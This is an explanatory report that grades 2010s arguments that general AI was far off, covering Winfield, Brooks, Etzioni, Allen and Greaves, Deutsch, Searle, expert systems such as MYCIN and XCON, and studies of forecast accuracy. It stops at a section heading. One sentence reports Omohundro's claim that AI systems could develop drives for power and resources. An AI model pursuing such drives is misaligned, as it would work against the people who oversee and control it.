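# Grading the 2010s arguments that general AI was far off

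## What the sceptics claimed, and how to grade an argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though researchers dispute the exact definition. People have forecast its arrival since the field began, and for nearly as long others have replied that it is much further off. The dispute intensified again between about 2011 and 2018. Here, "sceptics" are people who argued in those years that general AI was far off, whatever they thought of its dangers. "Optimists" are those who argued that it, or a major step towards it, was near, whether or not they welcomed it.

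In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test, by passing for human in conversation, around 2029. He put the "singularity", a vast expansion of intelligence through machines, in the mid-2040s. Google hired him in 2012. The Japan Times' *Computers to top humans by 2029* (2014) reported that in February 2014 he repeated his prediction that computers would outdo people within 15 years. By then the technique of deep learning was producing results that made such predictions sound less odd. Later that year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines far cleverer than people. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced similar fears, and the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a media "buzzing with concerns".

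Kurt Andersen surveyed the opposition for Vanity Fair that November, in an article reposted as *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His sceptics included the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor and Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. The roboticists Alan Winfield of UWE Bristol and Rodney Brooks wrote widely read posts in the same year. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks told readers to relax. Oren Etzioni, who ran Allen's AI institute, polled other researchers on the question. These people disagreed a good deal about how far off general AI was. Lanier thought humanlike machines likely by about 2100. The psychologist Gary Marcus said 20 to 50 years, according to Futurism's *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017), and another expert in the same round-up said "maybe many hundred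 years" (Crowder, 2017).

### What AI could do then, and what it can do now

A deep-learning system is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on a result. Training sets the weights, which start out random. In each round, the network produces an answer, and a program measures the error, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of rounds, the network can label photographs that weren't used in training.

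In 2012 such a network won the main international image recognition contest by a wide margin. Two years later, Brooks described the state of the art as telling whether a picture showed a cat, or detecting from sensor readings that a jet engine part was about to fail. Reading comprehension was poor. Etzioni's institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, and the news site Inverse reported that no team got above 60% on the multiple-choice questions alone. By 2018 machines had beaten the best human players at Go and could transcribe speech and translate passably, but each system still did only one kind of task.

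The language model changed that. It is a neural network first trained to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-fragment, and training raises the probability of the one that followed. The model writes by picking a likely word or fragment, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The language models of 2018 could not reliably write a page of coherent prose.

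In December 2026, the best AI systems work as agents, which take many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a code editor. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI. Robots have advanced more slowly. A report from the AI100 project, which Robohub noted in November 2026, lists embodied AI among the field's open grand challenges.

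### Impossible, far off, harmless

People called sceptics made three different claims about general AI: that it is impossible, that it is far off, and that it is not dangerous. This report grades only the claim that it is far off.

Few of the well-known sceptics thought general AI impossible. A November 2014 review of their arguments on the blog Utopia or Dystopia found none who ruled it out in theory. They disputed what current systems amounted to and when general AI might arrive. In a comment that BioEdge reprinted, one researcher whom Etzioni polled said, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

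Whether AI is dangerous is also a separate question from when it will arrive. Etzioni, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), argued for calm because the frightening stories confuse intelligence with autonomy, which could be true even of a machine built next year. Winfield treated the two questions separately, writing against the "doomsayers" in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster* (2014) five months after his post on dates. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, rejects the singularity but still sees an existential danger in autonomous machines. And Bostrom, whose book caused much of the alarm, thought the surveyed experts gave too little weight to late dates.

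Etzioni confused claims about timing with claims about danger when he reported his 2016 poll. He counted the researchers who answered "never" together with those who answered "more than 25 years", and offered the total as evidence that experts saw no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that the poll had not asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" himself, and he was worried about the risk.

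### Marking the parts

An argument about timing has a premise, a conclusion about when general AI will arrive, and an inference from one to the other. Each part gets one of four marks. "Held" means the evidence up to December 2026 supports it, and "failed" means the evidence contradicts it. "Held in part" means it is right for some tasks or on one fair reading. "Not yet decidable" means its date is still ahead or nobody has found a way to test it. A premise about the state of the art needs two checks, one for whether it was true when written and one for whether it stayed true long enough to support the conclusion.

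Readers most often skip the inference. Testing it means granting the premise and asking whether the conclusion follows. Brooks, for example, cited a study of past forecasts to show that nobody knows when human-level AI will come, but in the same post he wrote that it would most likely take centuries. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, replied that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit working on AI safety, quotes his comment. Brooks had other reasons for "centuries", but the premise that nobody knows, though true, did not support it.

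A true conclusion can also rest on a bad argument. Suppose someone had said in 1965 that general AI would not arrive by 2000 because no computer would ever beat the world chess champion. The forecast was right, but IBM's Deep Blue disproved the reason for it in 1997 by beating Garry Kasparov. Anyone who judged this forecaster on the date alone would also trust the next forecast, which would come from the same mistaken picture of what computers can do. It is just as common for an argument that was sensible, given what people knew, to have a false conclusion.

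### How Armstrong and colleagues graded earlier predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) provide the closest model for this kind of grading in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They first rewrote each prediction so that evidence could contradict it. This works even on arguments that seem to predict nothing. For example, the philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that machines could never equal minds. They suggested a testable version, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They then looked for unstated assumptions that the forecaster needed, and asked whether the remaining support was a model, a trend, a philosophical argument or somebody's judgement.

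Armstrong and colleagues applied this to five famous cases. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, predicted that ten men could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. The proposal came from the best-qualified people of the time and set out a careful plan, but its prediction was badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy in 1965 and predicted that the optimism would fade. It did, and Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was often "right for the right reasons", for instance about the ambiguity of ordinary language. But he went too far in writing that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines. They concede that the Dartmouth group deserved more trust than Dreyfus by any measure available at the time.

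They extracted three predictions from John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about understanding, and marked one of them too early to judge. They accepted that AI systems could develop the drives for power and resources that Steve Omohundro described, but found unstated assumptions behind his claim that such drives would very probably appear.

Kurzweil's score as a forecaster depends on who grades him. Nine volunteers assessed his 1999 predictions for 2009, which were split into 172 statements and given to them in random order. Of the 531 assessments, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were unclassifiable. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself, he scored 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another, both above 85%.

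Five cases chosen because they are famous cannot give a success rate for sceptics or anyone else, and the grades can become outdated. In 2014 Dreyfus earned credit for saying that computers could not cope with ambiguous language. Language models now cope with it routinely, so a grader today would have to say the claim was right for about half a century and then became wrong.

Hindsight also distorts grading, because people who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was obvious and to remember their own forecasts as better than they were. Armstrong and colleagues therefore ask the grader to ignore later events when judging whether a claim was reasonable, and to rely on the words written at the time, not on later clarifications. They also suggest imagining that someone else wrote the text. These steps do not remove the bias that comes from choosing which texts to grade. People repeat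 wrong predictions more often than right ones, and a blunt "never" more often than a hedged "perhaps forty years". A collection of well-remembered sceptical remarks will therefore contain too many embarrassing ones, which is a reason to prefer sceptics who explained their grounds at length.

Their paper also explains why the reasons deserve more attention than the dates. Of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, only 95 gave any timeline. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27. More than a third of all the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The authors suspected that the cause lay in the difference between "grind", where effort brings predictable progress, and "insight", where someone must have a new idea. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about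 prime numbers, because it is hard to see how anyone could forecast the year of the proof. If general AI did need insights of that order, the justified forecast in 2014 was a very wide range of dates, including early ones as well as those that were far off.

### When the conclusions fall due

Most of the sceptics' conclusions are predictions that an event will not happen before a stated year. Such a prediction can be proved wrong at any time before that year but can be proved right only once the year arrives, so it looks correct for most of the time before then. None of the dates below has arrived.

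Paul Allen and Mark Greaves were arguing against Kurzweil's date of 2045, according to *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. In Etzioni's 2016 poll of fellows of the main American AI society, the most common answer was "more than 25 years", so the year to check is 2041 (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*). Etzioni also said that human-level intelligence would not arrive "even in 20 years", according to Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*. Kapor has a $10,000 bet with Kurzweil.

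| Who | Made | What will not have arrived | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield | 2014 | Robots smarter than humans | 2029 |
| Kapor | 2002 | A computer that passes for human | End of 2029 |
| Etzioni | About 2015 | Human-level intelligence | 2035 |
| Most AAAI fellows who replied | 2016 | Superintelligence | 2041 |
| Allen and Greaves | 2011 | The singularity | 2045 |
| Brooks | 2014 | AI with a will of its own | No date ("most likely, centuries") |

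The third column matters as much as the last. The fellows answered a question about an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". If a machine only as good as an ordinary professional arrived in 2030, it would prove Etzioni's forecast wrong but not theirs.

Brooks's prediction of "centuries" could be proved wrong early, but nobody now alive will see it confirmed. We can instead grade nearer claims that the same view implies. Brooks offered one when he wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, that is, by 2044, but he did not say how to measure a lizard's intentionality. Etzioni later proposed warning signs for approaching AGI that are easier to check. The ones listed in *New article from Oren Etzioni* include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems.

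### Winfield's post, worked through

Winfield published the post *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* on 28 February 2014, in answer to Kurzweil's interview. He gives five bulleted reasons and adds three more underneath. The reasons are of quite different kinds.

The first argument concerns the goal. Winfield asks what "as smart as humans" means when people have logical, emotional and social intelligence rather than a single quantity of it. The premise held up, but it doesn't show that general AI was far off. A vague goal makes it hard to tell when someone has reached it, but doesn't slow progress towards it. The argument works better as a reminder that the full goal includes social skill as well as passing exams.

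Four of Winfield's reasons are that something is missing. He argues that intelligence needs a body, with hardware and software designed together. He compares computing power to the marble for a cathedral, which also needs a design and people who know how to build it. He says that machines cannot learn something and then apply it to completely different problems, and that human-level intelligence will require new theories of intelligence and new kinds of engineering. All four arguments have the same form: human-level intelligence requires X, nobody in 2014 knows how to supply X, so it will not arrive by 2029. This conclusion also assumes that finding X will take more than 15 years, and Winfield gives no separate support for that assumption.

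Several of these arguments can already be tested. The claim about bodies failed for intellectual work, since language models write software and prove theorems without them. It remains open for robots. The marble argument held in part. Better designs did matter, but the heading "Moore's Law will not help" (Moore's law is the steady growth in transistors per chip) was too strong, because much of the progress came from far larger training runs. The point about theories also held in part, since new network designs did arrive, but without the theory of intelligence that Winfield expected to come first.

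Winfield's remark about learning is the most useful one to grade, because it is about a specific ability. It was accurate in 2014, but today a single model translates, writes programs and works on mathematics without anyone rebuilding it for each task. For work done in text and code, the gap closed well before 2029. A sceptic can answer that the model has merely seen examples of everything, which is a serious objection with its own literature. Even so, the fact that the ability was elusive in 2014 turned out to be weak evidence about 2029. The same bullet mentions consciousness, but Winfield concedes that a robot as smart as a human would not need it.

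Two of Winfield's reasons concern the years of development and nurture that adult intelligence takes. He argues that even a robot built the day he wrote, with the right potential, might not mature by 2029. This argument failed for software, because a training run takes months and a developer can then copy the result any number of times without repeating the training. Robots are a harder case, though Robohub, which also carried Winfield's post, reported in November 2026 on robot swarms that learn by trial and error in simulation and keep the behaviour on real hardware.

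Winfield's last reason was that he knew of no very large, coordinated, multidisciplinary project on these problems, and a European one called Robot Companions had lost its bid for funding. That was true as far as he could tell, but the money came from competing companies instead. Six days earlier, on the same blog, he had used Google's purchase of a small British firm called DeepMind as an example of the press overreacting to an ordinary takeover. Two years later, DeepMind's program beat one of the world's best Go players. Few readers of the business pages in February 2014 would have judged the purchase differently, but it shows that the absence of a large public project was weak evidence about how fast the field would move.

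Winfield's conclusion can't be judged yet, because 2029 is more than two years away. It is also narrower than the claim it was answering. Kurzweil said computers would understand speech, learn from experience, make jokes and tell stories, and most of that is now ordinary. Winfield wrote about robots, so he and Kurzweil could both turn out to be right.

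## The argument from expert systems and from not understanding the mind

The history of expert systems lay behind Winfield's belief that human-level machines would need new theories of intelligence. These programs, the most successful AI of the 1970s and 1980s, reason with rules that people write by hand from the knowledge of specialists. Companies invested heavily in them but lost interest around 1990, because the systems were expensive to maintain and useless outside their specialities. Some sceptics of the 2010s concluded that the field would fail again, since it had promised human-level machines before and not delivered them. Others concluded that somebody would have to understand the mind before anyone could build one, because nobody had managed to write intelligence down rule by rule.

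### How an expert system works

In the early 1970s a group at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on which drugs to give for bacterial infections. Its makers describe the design in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. MYCIN's knowledge base holds what specialists know, mostly as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, works out what follows from those rules for a particular patient.

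*Details of the Consultation System* gives an English translation of Rule 37, which applies to an organism whose identity is not yet certain. If the organism has a negative Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test), is rod-shaped and grows in air, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The engine multiplies it by the certainty of the rule's least certain condition. If the stain and the air are certain but the shape has a certainty of only 0.5, rule 37 contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If another rule then supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, the engine closes half of the remaining gap to certainty, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7.

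MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To find out which organism is present, the program looks for rules with a conclusion about the organism, then for rules that would establish the conditions of those rules, and so on. If no rule supplies a fact, the program prompts the doctor for it. Afterwards it can list the rules behind its advice, so a doctor who disagrees can see which rule is at fault.

People had to enter all of this by hand. Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who was new to AI, turned what two specialists told him into rules. At each meeting he showed them what the program did with the rules they had stated last time, and they corrected it. The program's makers called this work knowledge engineering.

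The expert-systems approach produced good programs. Studies of MYCIN's decisions showed excellent performance, according to its makers' closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*. XCON, which chose and arranged the parts of VAX computers to suit each customer's order, was a commercial success. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made the computers, had already tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

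### Why the approach stalled

XCON's success made its upkeep a serious problem. Soloway (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about 60 changes a week, and each was becoming harder to make. Rules interact, even though they look independent on the page. XCON built each configuration step by step, and when several rules applied to the same partial configuration, the engine had to choose between them. A new rule could therefore displace an old one that had worked for years. DEC eventually developed a new rule language and began writing XCON's successor in it.

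MYCIN's makers found a related weakness. Some of its rules stated a cause, such as "streptomycin can cause deafness", and some stated part of a definition, such as "all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods". Others recorded a statistical correlation or a habit of experienced doctors. MYCIN stored them all in the same form and generally could not distinguish them. The program performed well anyway, but its makers came to think that separating these kinds of knowledge would make a knowledge base easier to build and maintain.

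The problem that mattered most for general AI was brittleness. Expert systems worked within a narrow range of cases and failed badly just outside it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that such systems focus narrowly on one task and often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave an example in 1984. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before. MYCIN had no rule covering this and no way to detect the omission.

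MYCIN's makers acknowledged that their method worked only on problems with a fixed list of possible answers (for MYCIN, the names of 120 organisms), a narrow scope and a limited vocabulary. They had intended to test the program on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

Douglas Lenat thought programs built on specialists' rules were brittle, failing at the edges of their subject, because they lacked the common sense that every child picks up. In 1984 he started a project called Cyc to write that knowledge down as well, and his team entered millions of logical sentences about the everyday world. In a 2014 essay on Robohub, Brooks called Cyc a "heroic effort" but wrote that no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from it. Pushpinder Singh at MIT had tried to collect common-sense facts faster by letting the public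 enter them on a website. Brooks wrote that researchers found both collections useful but were still struggling to do anything game-changing with them.

Cyc never formally ended. Lenat's company sold the system for business uses, and he worked on it until he died in 2023. That summer he and Gary Marcus proposed joining Cyc to language models, so that each could make up for the other's faults. By then language models could answer many everyday questions that nobody had written rules for. The premise that hand-written knowledge had failed as a route to general AI therefore held, and four decades of work on Cyc are the best evidence for it.

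### What a record of failure proves

The simplest conclusion from this history is that AI will disappoint again. Brooks supported it with Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) count of old forecasts. Their paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, was the first to analyse the database of 95 dated predictions that their later paper also used. They labelled 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to the predictions.

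Armstrong and Sotala had expected something like this, because people become good at judging things when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and forecasters of human-level AI get none. They did reject the claim that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths so that it can save them. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

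The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument, and they agreed that this was an error. It put several people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, in both groups. Their 2014 paper's finding that expert and non-expert dates were similarly spread probably has the same fault, since it came from the same database. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

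| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups do seem to differ. People who were trying to build AGI expected it soonest, which could reflect better information or the optimism that led them into the work. So the data did not support one of the two findings Brooks cited. The other, that forecasters favour dates about 20 years off, held for every group except the last.

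Even the claim that AI researchers had promised human-level machines and failed to deliver them was only partly true. Some famous, confident researchers did promise them, and people remember those promises. But when the AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI was more than 40 years away, and the database seems to include his whole survey as a single prediction. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that forecasts scattered over a century must mostly be wrong individually, though the distribution as a whole might still be informative.

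Even if the premise were wholly true, it would justify doubting both that general AI was near and that it was far off, as Sotala told Brooks. MIRI illustrated the point with the history of flight. An educated person in 1850 knew of many failed flying machines and could reasonably doubt that one would fly within 60 years. But they would have needed a good theory of flight to say that it was centuries away, and nobody had one. MIRI conceded that AI researchers might instead be in the position of someone in 1750, with a much longer wait ahead.

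Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much the failures alone should count. Suppose that every year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 had the same chance of producing general AI, and that the forecaster begins with no idea what that chance is. After n years without success, the probability of a further m years without success is then (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). In 2014, n was 58, so the probability that general AI would still be missing was 59/74, or about 80%, for 2029 and 59/259, or about 23%, for 2214.

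The formula ignores everything about AI except that it had not arrived, so these figures are not a serious forecast. But a person who argues only from past failure is using the same evidence, and should have allowed a one-in-five chance of general AI within 15 years and thought a wait of centuries unlikely. Past failure alone therefore did not support a prediction of "centuries", whenever general AI arrives.

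### Allen and Greaves: the brain is too complicated

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published a more substantial argument in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Kurzweil had extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing, and they answered that such laws of growth "will work until they don't" (reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011). They also argued that the singularity would need cleverer software as well as faster computers. Writing that software, they said, "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which science had barely begun to develop.

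AI Impacts later set the argument out in steps. There are three ways to get the software. Scientists could understand the brain in detail, engineers could copy a brain without that understanding, or they could build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each was unlikely by 2045.

Understanding the brain in time would require neuroscience to speed up enormously, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign of that. Important discoveries, such as the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons, had come irregularly. Allen and Greaves also described a "complexity brake", in which progress slows as scientists learn more about the brain, because each new level proves more complicated than the last.

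Copying a brain runs into the same difficulty, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlighted Allen and Greaves's point that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. They thought AI research was far from building intelligence from scratch, was not improving exponentially, and also faced the complexity brake. Existing programs were brittle. In their example, a program could not infer that a tightrope walker must have an excellent sense of balance.

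Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. He compared technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour can be predicted from the laws of thermodynamics even though the path of a single molecule can't. He argued that when a technology such as the vacuum tube reaches its limit, researchers come under pressure to find the next one, so the overall trend continues. In response to the point about complexity, he estimated that the brain's design takes up only tens of millions of bytes in the genome. Because a brain has around 100 trillion connections, he reasoned that most of its structure must be repetition. He granted that experience adds a great deal more information, but said that an AI system can learn from experience too.

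The size of the genome limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but it is little evidence of how long people will need to find such instructions. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years. Kurzweil's remark about experience has held up better. The code that defines and trains a language model can fit into a few thousand lines, while the trained network holds many billions of numbers, nearly all of them set by the training data.

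Kurzweil expected brain science to supply methods that would speed up AI and did not reject the idea that it would lead the way, though he noted that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, went further and wrote that nobody needs to understand the brain, because scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. He was right that understanding was unnecessary, but scanned brains played no part in the progress that followed.

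The fairest criticism possible before the results came in was made by AI Impacts, which pointed out that Allen and Greaves called progress slow and general AI distant but measured neither the pace nor the distance, so a reader could not tell whether 34 years would be enough.

### Deutsch: the missing philosophy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, argued in a 2012 essay, published in a short version by the Oxford Martin School (2012), that the obstacle was philosophical. He had no doubt that AGI was possible, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object to any level of detail, and a brain is a physical object. But he said the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

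His explanation was that researchers had the wrong theory of knowledge. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people form ideas by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses, not by extracting them from experience. In his view, the ability to create new explanations is what makes someone a person, and programmers can't write it unless they can say how it works. He was scathing about people who thought of an AGI as "a machine for translating experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas", and compared them to doctors trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

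In the full essay, Deutsch recalls seeing thousands of calendar dates in years beginning with "19", without exception, and not being at all surprised when they began with "20". He argues that he would have been surprised if people learned by assuming that the future will resemble the past. This is a good objection to a program that sees only a list of years, but the example leaves out most of what a person has learned from. A learner that also knows about arithmetic, other centuries and people's discussions of the millennium can predict the change from past experience.

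Ben Goertzel, who had helped to make "AGI" the usual term and was trying to build an AGI system, replied that October in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He blamed weak hardware, a lack of money for AGI research, and the difficulty of getting many different components of intelligence to work together in one system. He did not think a shortage of Popperian philosophy was holding the field back. His first two reasons look good now, because far more computing power and money brought rapid progress. The third looks weaker, because large networks trained on one simple objective acquired many abilities together, without anyone having to build each one separately and connect it to the rest.

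Deutsch gave no date, and his essay gives weaker support than it first appears to the claim that general AI was far off. He reasoned that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so this ability must come from the small difference between their DNA. He therefore found it plausible that the field needed only a single idea, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". Nobody can predict how long one idea will take to find. His inference from DNA is also doubtful, since a small genetic change may work only in combination with machinery that humans and apes share.

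### Programs that nobody designed

Allen, Greaves and Deutsch all assumed that building an intelligent program requires first knowing how intelligence works. That was true of expert systems, where somebody had to think of rule 37 before MYCIN could use it. The developers of a neural network choose the arrangement of its layers, the training data, the measure of error and the method for adjusting the weights. Training then produces whatever computation happens to reduce the error, without the developers choosing it.

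Neel Nanda and colleagues took one such computation apart in 2023. They had trained a small network to add two whole numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 113, much as people add hours on a clock. The network received examples but no method. The researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113. It then combined them in the way a school identity describes:

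cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the network in effect adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over its frequencies and picks the c with the largest total. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, and wrong answers get lower totals because the waves don't all peak together there. The method works very well, and hardly any programmer would think of adding numbers that way. The people who built the network learned how it worked only by studying it afterwards.

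A large language model has something like a million times as many weights, and nobody has a comparable account of a whole one. Yet such models now do much of what Allen and Greaves thought would need a theory of cognition. For example, when asked why a tightrope walker might be good at standing on one leg, they routinely mention balance. In 2011 a commenter on *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* guessed that by the time a machine could make that inference, strong AI would probably not be far off. People still disagree about whether that guess was right.

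Understanding the brain therefore mattered less than proponents of the complexity brake thought. Neuroscience may well be as slow as they said, but training needed data and computing power instead. The blog that reprinted the 2011 debate had added its own warning that anyone who programmed a network of neurons and then vastly expanded it in the hope of human-level intelligence would be in a "dead end trap" and waste billions. The warning was about brain-like simulations, and the units of a language model are only loosely like neurons, but making networks much larger was the approach that worked.

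A defender of Allen and Greaves can reply that developers did have to learn which network designs train reliably and how performance improves with size, and that some of this took ingenuity. But that knowledge is about training networks and doesn't explain human thought. Deutsch's defenders can say that today's systems still don't create explanations in his sense, although some have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His claim could still prove right about any human ability that turns out to need a theory. But the inference that theory must come first failed for intellectual work done in text and code. It is too early to judge Allen and Greaves's date of 2045.

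### The eighth-grade science test

No entry in the Allen AI Science Challenge scored above 60%, which gave a measure of how far machines were from ordinary schoolroom understanding. Allen's institute took the questions from New York's Regents science exam and opened the contest after its own program had failed. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reported Etzioni's conclusion that superhuman results on narrow tasks such as Go did not carry over to a broad range of tasks, and that programmers would have to find a way to turn "narrow, highly engineered systems" into general ones.

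Guessing among four answers gives 25% on multiple choice, so a score of 60% is good for a machine but weak for a pupil. The leading entries relied heavily on searching textbooks and similar sources for passages that matched the question. That method works when a book states the answer and fails when the question requires combining two facts.

In September 2019 the institute announced that its program Aristo had scored more than 90% on the eighth-grade exam and more than 80% on the twelfth-grade one. These scores excluded questions that had diagrams or needed a written answer. Current models can read diagrams and write answers too. Etzioni's premise was true when he stated it and remained true for about three years. Researchers still did not know how a 14-year-old understands science, and most of the late improvement came from adding language models that other groups had trained on large amounts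 of general text.

### What poor understanding still costs

The sceptics were right that people did not understand intelligence, and people still don't. This did not prevent anyone from building capable systems, but it does limit how far anyone can trust them. When MYCIN gave bad advice, its makers could find the rule responsible and rewrite it. The developer of a language model cannot look up the rule behind a wrong answer. The model will produce an explanation on request, but this is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the answer. Retraining may correct the mistake, and it may also change other behaviour that nobody thought to check.

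Bobrow and colleagues' complaint about expert systems also applies to these much broader programs. A user can't tell from the weights where the model's competence ends. Developers find out by testing, but testing covers only the cases they think of, and the user may have a different one. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, can explain very small networks well but large ones only in part. Until they can do better, a hospital or power company that wants to rely on a model has to judge it largely by its record, without the kind of analysis engineers can do for a bridge.

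## The argument that general intelligence needs consciousness

Allen, Greaves and Deutsch thought that engineers lacked the knowledge to build a mind. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program, however good, does not produce a mind. In The New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014, he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The 4th Revolution*, in which Luciano Floridi, another Oxford philosopher, describes people as sharing an "infosphere" with smart machines. Searle thought both authors had overlooked consciousness, meaning the feeling and awareness a person has while awake or dreaming. He argued that computers have no consciousness and therefore have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

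### The Chinese room

Searle published his best-known argument in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant it to show conclusively that digital computers cannot understand language or think, then or in the future.

Searle imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside hand in symbols, and he follows the rules to decide which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are questions and the ones going out are answers. In a 1990 version, the rule book is so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. When asked his favourite colour, he replies that it is blue but that he also likes green a lot, without knowing that the conversation is about colours.

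The rule book stands for the program, and Searle stands for the computer. He follows the program perfectly but understands nothing, so following a program can't be enough for understanding. A program's rules depend only on the shapes of symbols (their syntax), not on what the symbols mean (their semantics).

Many people reply that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rules and baskets understands Chinese. When Almond (2009) raised this in an interview, Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, in an open field. The whole system would then be inside him, he said, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Almond suggested that the memorised program might create a second mind, which would answer "yes" in Chinese to a question that the man answered "no" in English. Searle called this as desperate as the first reply, because the second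 mind would also have no way to attach meanings to the symbols.

But the dispute is over whether following rich enough rules could be a way of attaching meaning, and Searle's answer relies on the reader sharing his intuition that it couldn't. There is reason to distrust that intuition, because nobody has a reliable sense of what a process as long as a language model's computation could or couldn't amount to. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word-fragment. A man in a room doing one a second would need more than 6,000 years.

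### What depends on an observer

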